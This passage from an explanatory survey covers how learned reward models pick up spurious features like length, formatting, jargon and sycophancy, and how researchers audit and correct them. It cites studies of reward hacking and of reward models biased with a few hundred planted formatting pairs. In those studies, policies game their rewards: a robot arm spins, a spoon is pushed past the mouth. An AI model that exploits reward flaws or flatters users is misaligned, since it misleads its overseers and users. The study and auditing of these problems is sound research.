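| Accurate answers | 50% | 88% | 90% |
| Long answers | 50% | 58% | 79% |
| Long among accurate | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Long among inaccurate | 40% | 40% | 64% |

In the middle column, optimising for accuracy alone raises the share of long answers from 50% to 58%, because accurate answers were longer to begin with. Growth in length therefore does not by itself prove that there is an error, and a developer who penalised length in this case would be correcting one that doesn't exist.

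The right-hand column shows that padding need not lower accuracy. The bonus raises it slightly, from 88% to 90%, because accurate answers are more often long and so receive the bonus more often. The policy is not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, since 90% is far above the reference policy's 50%, and someone who tracked only the true reward would see nothing wrong.

A drawback of the bonus is that it leaves the policy further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 0.46 nats compared with 0.33 nats for the policy in the middle column. Optimising for accuracy alone could have reached about 94% accuracy at 0.46 nats.

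Best-of-N allows the same test without training a policy. If the best of N answers is selected using the true reward, with ties broken at random, the selection depends only on the relevant features, so the irrelevant ones again keep their proportions. With N = 4 and the same reference policy, the chance that at least one answer is accurate is 94%. Selection with either reward yields an accurate answer at this rate, since a bonus of 0.5 never outweighs the point for accuracy. But 60% of the accurate answers selected with the true reward are long, compared with 81% of those selected with the learned reward. Training can change a network's style for reasons unrelated to the reward, such as an imperfect optimiser. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it leaves the network unchanged, so only the selection can change the proportions.

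### The list of relevant features has to be complete

The derivation assumes that z contains everything that affects the true reward. If something is missing, length can shift even when the policy is optimised for the true reward. In the earlier example of careful writers, if correct names are missing from the list, optimising for R makes long answers more common among the accurate ones, and the test wrongly indicates a length bonus.

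The optimal policy can favor long answers even when long and short answers have the same average reward, which is what Lamparth and colleagues require for length to be a spurious feature. Suppose that short accurate answers all have a true reward of 1, while half of the long ones have 0.5 and half have 1.5, because a longer answer has more room for both good and bad material. Length is then spurious by their definition. But the optimal policy depends on the average of exp(R/β), which is 7.4 for the short answers and 11.4 for the long ones when β = 0.5. The share of long answers among the accurate ones would rise from 60% under the reference policy to about 70%.

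A shift is therefore strong evidence of a length bonus only if the labels for accuracy and other relevant features capture nearly all of the variation in the true reward. Otherwise, the researcher should check whether the long answers that the policy now prefers are better in some way that the labels don't cover.

### What the reference policy never shows

If a feature does not vary in the reference policy's answers, such as a greeting that begins every answer, we cannot use those answers to tell whether it affects the true reward. The KL-penalised optimum does not help either, because it assigns zero probability to any answer that the reference policy never produces.

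Language models give almost every text some small probability, so in practice the problem is that some texts are rare. In the example with the nonsense phrase, a researcher who drew 1,000 answers from the reference policy would have a 37% chance of never seeing the phrase, even though optimisation could make it dominate the optimised policy's answers.

A feature can also become relevant as the policy changes. Suppose the reference policy's answers run from 50 to 300 words, a range in which length doesn't affect the true reward, but answers of 2,000 words get a lower reward because readers give up on them. Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, length would be spurious on the reference policy's answers but relevant on those of a policy that has learned to write very long ones. Under the causal definition, length was relevant all along, but the reference policy's answers could not show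 it. A policy trained with a length bonus moves towards long answers, on which the original test had no data.

The true reward is rarely available, and a second reward model used in its place would make length look relevant if it shared the preference for length. Comparing proportions requires only labels for the relevant features, not a complete score for each answer. Experts who can't say exactly how good an answer is may still be able to say whether it is accurate. With 200 accurate answers from each policy, the standard error of the difference in the share of long answers is about 4.5 percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 80% would be easy to see. Someone still has to decide which features matter, which requires some knowledge of the true reward.

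### Behaviour without a known reference policy

All of this also requires knowing the reference policy. Suppose an outsider sees only the final policy in the example and finds that 80% of its accurate answers are long. If that share was 60% under the reference policy, the learned reward contains a bonus of 0.5 for length. If it was 50%, the bonus is about 0.7, and if it was already 80%, there is no bonus.

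The problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, start from the many-step version of the formula for the optimum:

log π_best(a | s) = log π_ref(a | s) + ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )/β

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Demonstrations provide information only about the left side. A change in Q can offset any change in the assumed reference policy, so Chen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations do not separate the two without further assumptions. Their method takes the reference policy as given.

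They tested how much the choice of reference policy matters on three simulated bodies, using the same demonstrations with two assumed policies. One made all actions equally likely. The other was a bell-shaped distribution from a frozen network that had not been fitted to the demonstrations. For a swimmer, the return was 285 with the uniform policy and 208 with the bell-shaped one. For a hopper, the bell-shaped policy did better, with 3,868 against 3,414. For a walker, the returns were 4,933 with the uniform policy and 4,722 with the bell-shaped one, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the bell-shaped result. The choice clearly mattered for the swimmer and probably for the hopper. These returns measure how useful the recovered rewards were, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the rewards changed.

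The formula also shows how the test of proportions has to change in tasks with many steps. In these tasks, a policy favours actions with a high Q, which includes later reward. An action that earns nothing now can become more common because it leads to reward later, so z has to include everything that affects reward now or later. Even with a known reference policy, the ratio of the two policies determines Q only up to an amount that depends on the state. Chen and colleagues need an extra step to estimate that amount before they can work out the reward, and their results got worse without it.

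### How much can an optimal policy reveal about its environment?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study the related question of how much an optimal policy reveals about its environment. If an observer knows the reward in an environment with n states and m actions, but not how actions lead from one state to another, learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

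The proof uses the fact that there are mⁿ deterministic policies, since each chooses one of m actions in each of n states. Relabeling the actions turns an environment where one policy is optimal into an environment where another is, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Ties for the optimal policy have probability zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the total, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

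The result depends on several assumptions:

- The observer starts with a uniform prior over transition probabilities, or with another prior that does not change when someone relabels the actions.
- The policy sees the exact state, has no memory, never acts at random and is exactly optimal.
- The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state.

Within these limits, the number of bits is the same for every reward. It is also the same whether the policy maximises discounted reward, average reward or total reward over a fixed number of steps, apart from a minor condition on one-step tasks.

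With 10 states and 4 actions, the policy is one of about a million, so it carries 20 bits and can't provide more than that about anything. The environment has 360 independent transition probabilities, so 20 bits leave most of it unknown. An observer who knew neither the environment nor the reward would have to learn about both from the same 20 bits.

The result doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot trained with a KL penalty, which samples its answers and gets a reward that depends on the answer. Sampling makes such a policy more informative in one respect, because comparing its probabilities with those of a known reference policy also shows the size of the differences in reward, in units of β. A policy that always takes the best action shows only which action is best.

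## Why do reward models learn to score things that raters do not value?

A reward model can learn to score length, or any other feature that raters don't value, for two main reasons. Several reward functions may fit the comparisons about equally well, so training can produce a wrong one. The labels may also favour the feature.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose raters compare two answers to each of four questions.

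| Question | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra, with a sentence on its history | Sydney |
| What is 7 × 8? | 56, with the working | 54 |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot, with a note on her real name | Jane Austen |
| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 100 °C, with the value in Fahrenheit | 90 °C |

Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred response is accurate and long, and the rejected response is neither. If a reward model gives *a* points for accuracy and *b* points for length, the preferred response always scores *a* + *b* points higher, so the training loss depends only on this sum. A reward for length alone therefore fits the labels exactly as well as a reward for accuracy alone, although it doesn't depend on the question.

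The next table compares three rewards with a + b = 2. The last column gives the share of accurate answers under each reward's KL-penalised optimum with β = 1. The reference policy is the one from the previous section, half of whose answers were accurate.

| Points for accuracy | Points for length | Predicted chance of the raters' choice in the four pairs | Predicted chance that a short, accurate answer beats a long, inaccurate one | Accurate answers after optimisation |
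|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% | 77% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 58% |

All three rewards would have the same accuracy on a test set collected in the same way. Comparisons between short, accurate answers and long, inaccurate ones would distinguish them, because the gap in those comparisons is a − b. If raters choose the short answer 88% of the time, a − b is 2, so length adds nothing. If they choose it 73% of the time, a − b is 1, so accuracy adds 1.5 points and length adds 0.5.

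Without pairs that separate accuracy from length, the training procedure determines how much each contributes to the reward. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two inputs, accuracy and length, each of which is 0 or 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent always changes them by the same amount, so they stay equal. If the length input is 0 or 2 instead, its weight grows twice as fast, and length contributes four times as much to the score as accuracy. Real reward models are far more complicated, but a similar tendency probably favours features that a network already represents strongly. Length is also much easier to compute than accuracy.

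### When is the ambiguity harmless?

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data can determine about a reward. Let f(R) be the data that a true reward R would produce, and let g(R) be what a developer wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. Even with unlimited data, a learner may end up with any reward that would have produced the same data. This ambiguity, which they call partial identifiability, is harmless if

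f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

For a chatbot, comparisons cannot detect a shift that a reward adds to every answer to the same prompt. The shift is harmless in training, because it cancels against the normalising sum Z(x) in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. No other difference is harmless in this way. If two rewards r₁ and r₂ have the same KL-penalised optimum, then

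r₁(x, y) − r₂(x, y) = β log( Z₁(x)/Z₂(x) )

for every answer that the reference policy can write, and the right side depends only on the prompt. The three rewards in the table differ by more than that, which is why they lead to different policies.

In tasks with many steps, the counterpart to this shift is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here γ is the discount factor and Φ can be any function of the state. In the discounted sum of rewards along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total for every trajectory from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

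Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons leave only two ambiguities in the reward if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare every possible pair of trajectories infinitely often. The reward can still change by potential shaping, with Φ taking the same value at every starting state, and it can change arbitrarily in situations that no policy can reach. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot, so comparisons could in principle separate accuracy from length. The four comparisons above fail to do so only because they do not include the pairs needed to tell the two apart.

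The proof works only if raters sometimes make mistakes. A perfectly consistent rater who prefers A to B and B to C reveals only the order, which fits rewards of 3, 2 and 0 as well as rewards of 3, 1 and 0. A robot that must choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C should take B under the first set of rewards and gamble under the second. Bradley–Terry raters reverse their choice more often when two options are close, so how often they do so shows how large the gap is. Gap sizes also matter for chatbots, because the KL-penalised optimum depends on them.

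An ambiguity that was harmless in training can become harmful if the environment changes. If a cleaning robot's training data comes from a house with a locked cellar, the raters' comparisons don't constrain the reward for what the robot does in the cellar. This can cause harm only if the cellar is later unlocked.

Demonstrations constrain the learned reward less than comparisons do. Suppose the demonstrator is a robot that sometimes crosses an icy path and falls half the time. Its choices depend only on the average reward of crossing, so a reward of 1 for a safe crossing and −1 for a fall fits them just as well as a reward of −5 for a safe crossing and 5 for a fall. If the robot gets spiked shoes and no longer falls, the first reward favours crossing and the second penalises it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the learned reward can take any value for actions whose consequences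 have changed. Comparisons of individual trajectories avoid this particular problem because the rater sees whether the robot fell.

The test by Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how large a loss an ambiguity could cause. They look for the choice whose worst loss is smallest across all the rewards that fit the feedback. They point out that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits and treat it as the true one.

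In the example with accuracy and length, suppose that a and b are unknown but non-negative and add up to 2. A policy that can write a long, accurate answer loses nothing by doing so, because that answer earns 2 points under every reward that fits. But if it must choose between a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one, either choice could earn 2 points less than the other. The robust solution is to flip a coin, which on average earns at most 1 point less than the better choice. This is cautious but rather unhelpful, since any person would know to choose the accurate answer. Unless someone supplies more information, the method guards equally against every reward that fits, including absurd ones.

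### High test accuracy and poor policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this failure in rewards learned from comparisons. It used simulated robot tasks with a true reward written as code. The three main tasks were reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

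The training examples came from an expert policy with different amounts of random action added, and pairs of examples were labelled by their true reward, without any noise. A small neural network learned a reward from 52,326 pairs, and a policy was then trained on that reward. The network's inputs included everything needed to compute the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
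|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor policy training does not explain these failures, because the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks. In Reacher, for instance, it gave the bad policy 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin because the reward network gave angular velocity a small positive weight. Angular velocity has no direct effect on the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data. The weight hardly affected predicted rewards on that data, but it added a large amount once the policy could spin the arm at very high speeds.

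Tien and colleagues use the term "distractor features" for inputs that don't affect the true reward. When they removed these from Reacher, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost linearly with the number of distractors they left in. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the main error involved a relevant feature. In almost all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth predicted reward about as well as the distance between them. The policy learned to push the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

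Missing comparisons are part of the explanation. The 52,326 pairs are all the possible pairs among 324 trajectories, so they cover much less behaviour than the same number of pairs drawn from separate trajectories would. But missing comparisons cannot fully explain the problem, because the learned reward also got about 5% of the Reacher training pairs wrong. The labels were noise-free, so the true reward would have ranked every pair correctly. The data therefore contained evidence against the learned reward that was not used in training.

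The itch-scratching task supports the same conclusion. The true reward depends on whether the robot has made a scratching motion, which combines contact, movement and force. The network had all the inputs it needed to detect this motion, but more data and larger networks did not help. Tien and colleagues greatly improved performance by adding an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched. In a simpler running-cheetah task, where the true reward depends mostly on forward speed, they found a clearly misidentified reward only with the smallest dataset.

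Hiding relevant information from the reward model also caused failures. In one version of the feeding task, policies succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included what happened to the food and 4% of the time when they didn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information in its own inputs, so only the reward model needed it.

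Tien and colleagues found that label noise made policies trained on learned rewards worse, even though the reward models' test accuracy stayed high. They simulated four kinds of rater: one who followed the Bradley–Terry model, one who gave more weight to recent events, one who skipped pairs of bad trajectories, and one who chose wrongly 10% of the time. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5%.

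Bradley–Terry noise hurt because each pair had only one label, so the noise mostly added errors. The theory that this noise reveals the sizes of the gaps assumes that raters judge each pair many times. In the feeding task, noisy labels produced a reward closer to the true one on the training data (a distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165, where 0 means equivalent) but further from it on the states that policies visited later (0.164 compared with 0.130).

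Tien and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked. In the first, they labelled ten trajectories from the latest policy and retrained the reward model each round, for 50 rounds. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. In the second, they penalised the policy for leaving the training data, using a separate fixed network to estimate how far it had moved. This made performance worse, apparently because the policy exploited errors in that network too. They describe the first attempt as preliminary, and a better version of either remedy might still work.

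All of these reward models were small networks with a few dozen inputs or fewer, trained from scratch. A language model has already learned far more about what its inputs mean, so their failure rates may not apply to it. In either case, accuracy on held-out pairs can't show that a reward is right for behaviour those pairs don't include.

### When the labels favour the wrong feature

Researchers can distinguish an error in the reward model from an error in the labels by showing raters a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one. If the raters choose the short answer but the model scores the long one higher, the model has not learned their preferences correctly. If both favor the long answer, the model's scores match the preferences it was trained to predict, and the error is in the labels.

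Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, deliberately created errors of the second sort. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a public set of comparisons. They then added a small number of pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting, and always marked the formatted answer as the winner. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on this data and tested it on 200 pairs per format that also differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model should prefer the formatted answer in about half of these pairs.

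| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 500 pairs or fewer were enough to produce the biases in the last row. Zhang and colleagues also conclude from the first row that removing all bold text from the data doesn't remove the bias. That evidence is weaker, because 57.5% is only about two standard errors from 50%.

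The structure of the data helps explain why so few pairs had such a large effect. In each added pair, only formatting can explain the label. In a simple additive reward with b points for bold text, such a pair contributes −log σ(b) to the loss, which keeps falling as b grows. No other pair contains bold text, so nothing pushes b back down. The share of biased pairs affects how fast b grows during training, but not the direction in which it moves. In ordinary data, where bold text appears in both winners and losers, the same few hundred pairs would probably have less influence.

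Zhang and colleagues then used biased reward models to select and train policies. In these examples, the reward model's training data included 0.7% added pairs for bold text and 1.4% for lists. As N grew in best-of-N, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. There was also some increase with the reward model trained without added pairs.

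Training had a larger effect. In the next comparison, the starting policy used bold text in 0.4% of its answers. This rose to 4.2% after one round of DPO on a fixed set of answers, to 22.7% after PPO, and to 26.9% after three rounds of DPO, each using new answers from the latest policy. When training uses new answers, the policy can keep increasing whatever the reward model scores highly.

These increases do not measure the effect of the added pairs alone. Zhang and colleagues also report on a policy from an earlier project, which used the same starting point, repeated DPO and a reward model that nobody had deliberately biased. That policy used bold text in 41.5% of its answers. Its reward model had learned from a larger set of ordinary comparisons, in which formatting may have accompanied better answers or simply appealed to raters.

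Ordinary preference labels are correlated with length and formatting. In about 50,000 votes by users of a public website for comparing chatbots, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. When GPT-4 judged a different set of answers, the averages were 325 and 239. Zhang and colleagues found that both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with more bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, which people didn't. These are correlations, so they don't show how much of the extra length was useful. But a developer who uses GPT-4 in place of human raters can evidently introduce preferences that people don't have.

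Labels can also mislead because the assumed model of the rater is wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study learning from demonstrations and distinguish this problem from ambiguity. They argue that no simple model fully captures how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, so some error of this kind will always remain.

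The same problem arises with comparisons. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model but click at random one time in ten. If the better answer leads by 2 points, raters choose it 84% of the time, and a model that doesn't allow for random clicks infers a lead of 1.7. If it leads by 4 points, raters choose it 93% of the time and the inferred lead is 2.6. The model still ranks the answers correctly, but the larger gap shrinks much more than the smaller one, and unlimited data would not correct this. Raters may also make more systematic mistakes, for instance when they can't see everything that makes an answer good or bad.

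### Could labels also record the rater's state?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stress or distress changes what raters prefer. It suggests that raters under sustained strain may favour answers that give emotional validation first and practical advice later. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

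Their model is simple. Suppose raters would normally prefer one answer with probability p₀, and that a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose state changes this probability by δ. The average probability becomes

p₀ + fδ

Collecting more labels under the same conditions reduces random noise but does not change fδ. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average rises to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly scores the favoured answer log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12 points higher. This difference is small, but the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/β), which is about 1.3 when β = 0.5 and 3.3 when β = 0.1.

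Averaging across raters doesn't remove the shift if their states tend in one direction, even if those states are independent. Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it makes their labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. This makes a shift harder to measure but doesn't make it larger.

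Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite no demonstration of this effect in preference data, and all the numbers in their model are illustrative. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. They acknowledge that direct evidence about raters who rank chatbot answers is limited.

A planned pilot study would measure emotional validation in the answers of three versions of one open language model, taken from successive stages of its training. The study could show whether the measures work, but not whether raters' states caused any difference. Companies may also deliberately train chatbots to sound warm.

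Testing this directly would require either records of what each rater saw and chose over time, which companies rarely publish, or an experiment that assigned raters to different working conditions and had them compare the same pairs. Held-out labels from the same raters can't be used to detect the effect, because they would contain the same shift.

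## How can irrelevant features be found in a reward model before it is used?

A reward model can score any text, so developers can test it on specially written answers before they use it to train a policy. The most direct test compares the scores of two answers that differ only in one feature, such as length. Researchers call the two answers a counterfactual pair, because each shows what the other would have scored if only that feature had been different.

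An audit applies the causal definition of relevance to the learned reward. A feature is a problem if changing it moves the learned reward but not the true reward, or moves the two in opposite directions. The audit therefore needs some measure of what people value, as well as the reward model.

### Rewriting each answer twice

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) audited five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). It used 100 questions per feature. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion that an answer could flatter, and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

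They made each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, for example by making it longer.
3. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to weaken the feature again.

The audit compares the versions from steps 2 and 3 and leaves out the original, because rewriting can change more than the feature. Suppose the original scores 2.0 and the longer version 2.8, but GPT-4o also polished the wording. If GPT-4o then shortens the longer version and the result scores 2.3, 0.3 of the gain came from rewriting and 0.5 from length. This correction works if rewriting has the same side effects when it adds the feature as when it removes it.

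Three people then judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher. Miscalibration is the share in which the higher-scoring version is not the one the human majority chose.

Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of comparisons, scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models favoured the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people in 20.9%. The models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. Across the five features tested, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

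Reward models and people can have the same skew towards a feature and still disagree about individual pairs of answers. The reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. Unrelated choices with skews of 47.5% and 20.9% would disagree about 48% of the time, so the models' choices on jargon were almost no help in predicting people's.

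Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the change in each feature with the choices on the edited pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 for people, who were slightly averse to these features overall, and +0.36 for the reward model, which moderately favoured them.

Some of this may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, perhaps because answers with jargon were often more expert in other ways. In the edited pairs, where that advantage should be gone, people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. The raters and questions also differed, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable.

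Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. The reported agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only about one in six length pairs, but on more than half of the vagueness pairs. The vagueness result is therefore statistically the strongest, but its judges were researchers who already regarded vagueness as a flaw.

Developers who use language models as judges in place of human raters can test those models with the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

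Like accuracy, skew ignores the size of the score gap, so a reward model with a lower skew can be far more dangerous to optimise against. For example, a model that adds 0.01 points to every list has a skew of 100%, while one that adds 5 points to one list in ten and subtracts 0.01 from the rest has a skew of only 10%.

### Retraining on the edited answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the four models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add that feature to the losing answer, and kept the same winner. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature as extra training data, sometimes mixed with ordinary pairs. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

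| Feature | Change in skew | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so training against these features moved the models away from people's preferences. The models favoured longer answers much less often after training, but their agreement with people on length hardly increased. They had apparently learned to score long answers lower without learning which long answers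 people like.

### Questions with known answers

A reward model can be tested without human votes when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models this way in *One Bias After Another*. Four were among the best available and scored between 69.8% and 89.4% on the benchmark RewardBench 2. The fifth, based on an older network called DeBERTa, scored 26.4%.

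One test for the effect of length used school mathematics problems, each with a correct solution and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. A language model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. If length doesn't affect the reward model, it should score the expanded solution above the incorrect one as often as it does the short correct solution.

To express uncertainty, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. They argue that a reward model should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, a hedged correct answer above any wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer at least as high as a direct wrong one.

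The sycophancy test added a suggested answer to the user's question. It counted only questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion, so a lack of knowledge could not explain a higher score for a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong one | Long correct answer beats wrong one | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
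|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63% |
| AllenAI Llama, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork Qwen, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork Qwen, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43% |

The older model strongly favoured longer answers, but the four newer ones penalised them. The newer models' developers had tried to remove this preference from the training data, and Fein and colleagues think this introduced the opposite bias. A developer who tested only for a preference for longer answers would have missed the bias against them.

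They also found two biases that they describe as new for reward models. The first is a position bias, in which accuracy changed with where the correct answer appeared in a list of options. The newer models tended to favour the first option over the last, while DeBERTa tended to favour the last over the first. The second is a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

One test measured style by calculating how probable each of 4,800 answers was under a given language model, relative to the median for a panel of others, and then correlated this relative probability with the reward. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Nobody edited the answers, so quality could account for part of the correlation.

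Fein and colleagues call a bias simple if they can reduce it by removing one or a few directions from the network's internal activations. Length, uncertainty and position biases were simple, although position bias fell clearly in only some of the models. The AllenAI model's success rate for long correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5% after the removal.

Sycophancy was harder to remove because the same direction also carried useful information. On the mathematics questions, the edit made the AllenAI model side with wrong users more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%). It also made the model much less likely to follow users who were right when the model had been wrong. Fein and colleagues also classify style as hard to remove because it is entangled with content and can have many sources.

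### Searching without a list of suspects

These audits can find only the features that someone thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to propose the features. The language model reads a question and two answers that the reward model has scored, then writes short descriptions of what the higher-scoring answer does differently, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

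To test a description, another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Each new training pair combines a description that passes both checks with one that fails, and DPO trains the explainer to favour the one that passes.

He and colleagues tested the trained explainers on three reward models, with 300 new pairs of answers for each. Between 38% and 48% of the descriptions passed both checks, compared with 35–38% for untrained GPT-4o and 19–23% for an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Training helps, but more than half of the descriptions still fail. If an edit moved the score up or down at random, a description would pass both checks about a quarter of the time, so passing once is weak evidence. A feature that keeps passing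 on many different answers is much more convincing.

He and colleagues then ran the method on 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B and grouped the descriptions that passed. They identified six possible biases:

- padding
- polished, prestigious wording
- repeating the user's context back
- covering more than the user asked
- assertive phrasing
- precise statements of uncertainty.

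A language model helped decide which of the confirmed behaviours had little to do with quality. The edits can show that the reward model responds to a behaviour, but not that people are indifferent to it. For example, a precise statement of uncertainty is useful if it is accurate, but one edit makes an answer worse by adding "roughly 80–90% confidence" with no basis for the figure.

They also used the six biases to retrain reward models, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a benchmark of reward-hacking examples rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so knowing the biases accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

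### Reading the network's activations

Another approach looks for features inside the reward model. At each layer, the network represents a text as a list of numbers, x, called its activations. A single number usually reflects many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites x as a combination of a few features chosen from a much larger set:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) )

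x̂ = W_dec z + b

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Only a few entries of z are nonzero for any text, so each feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained one with 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at once, on reward models that judge the safety of answers. For feature i, let hᵢ⁺ be its total activation over the preferred answers and hᵢ⁻ its total over the rejected ones. They rank features by the size of

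sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

where the constant C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then reads the texts that activate the top features and rates how relevant each feature is to safety. On a random sample of 500 features, it gave exactly the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

Shi and colleagues check the selected features by altering the training data. They use 32 of the features to find the comparisons that matter most for safety, alter a small share of those comparisons, and train new reward models. The safety scores change as expected, while performance on ordinary chat stays nearly the same. This supports the set of 32 features as a whole, but doesn't show how any single feature affects the score.

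The method was designed to find relevant features, so it uses GPT-4o's ratings to discard patterns that separate preferred from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety. Someone looking for spurious features would want to examine those discarded patterns.

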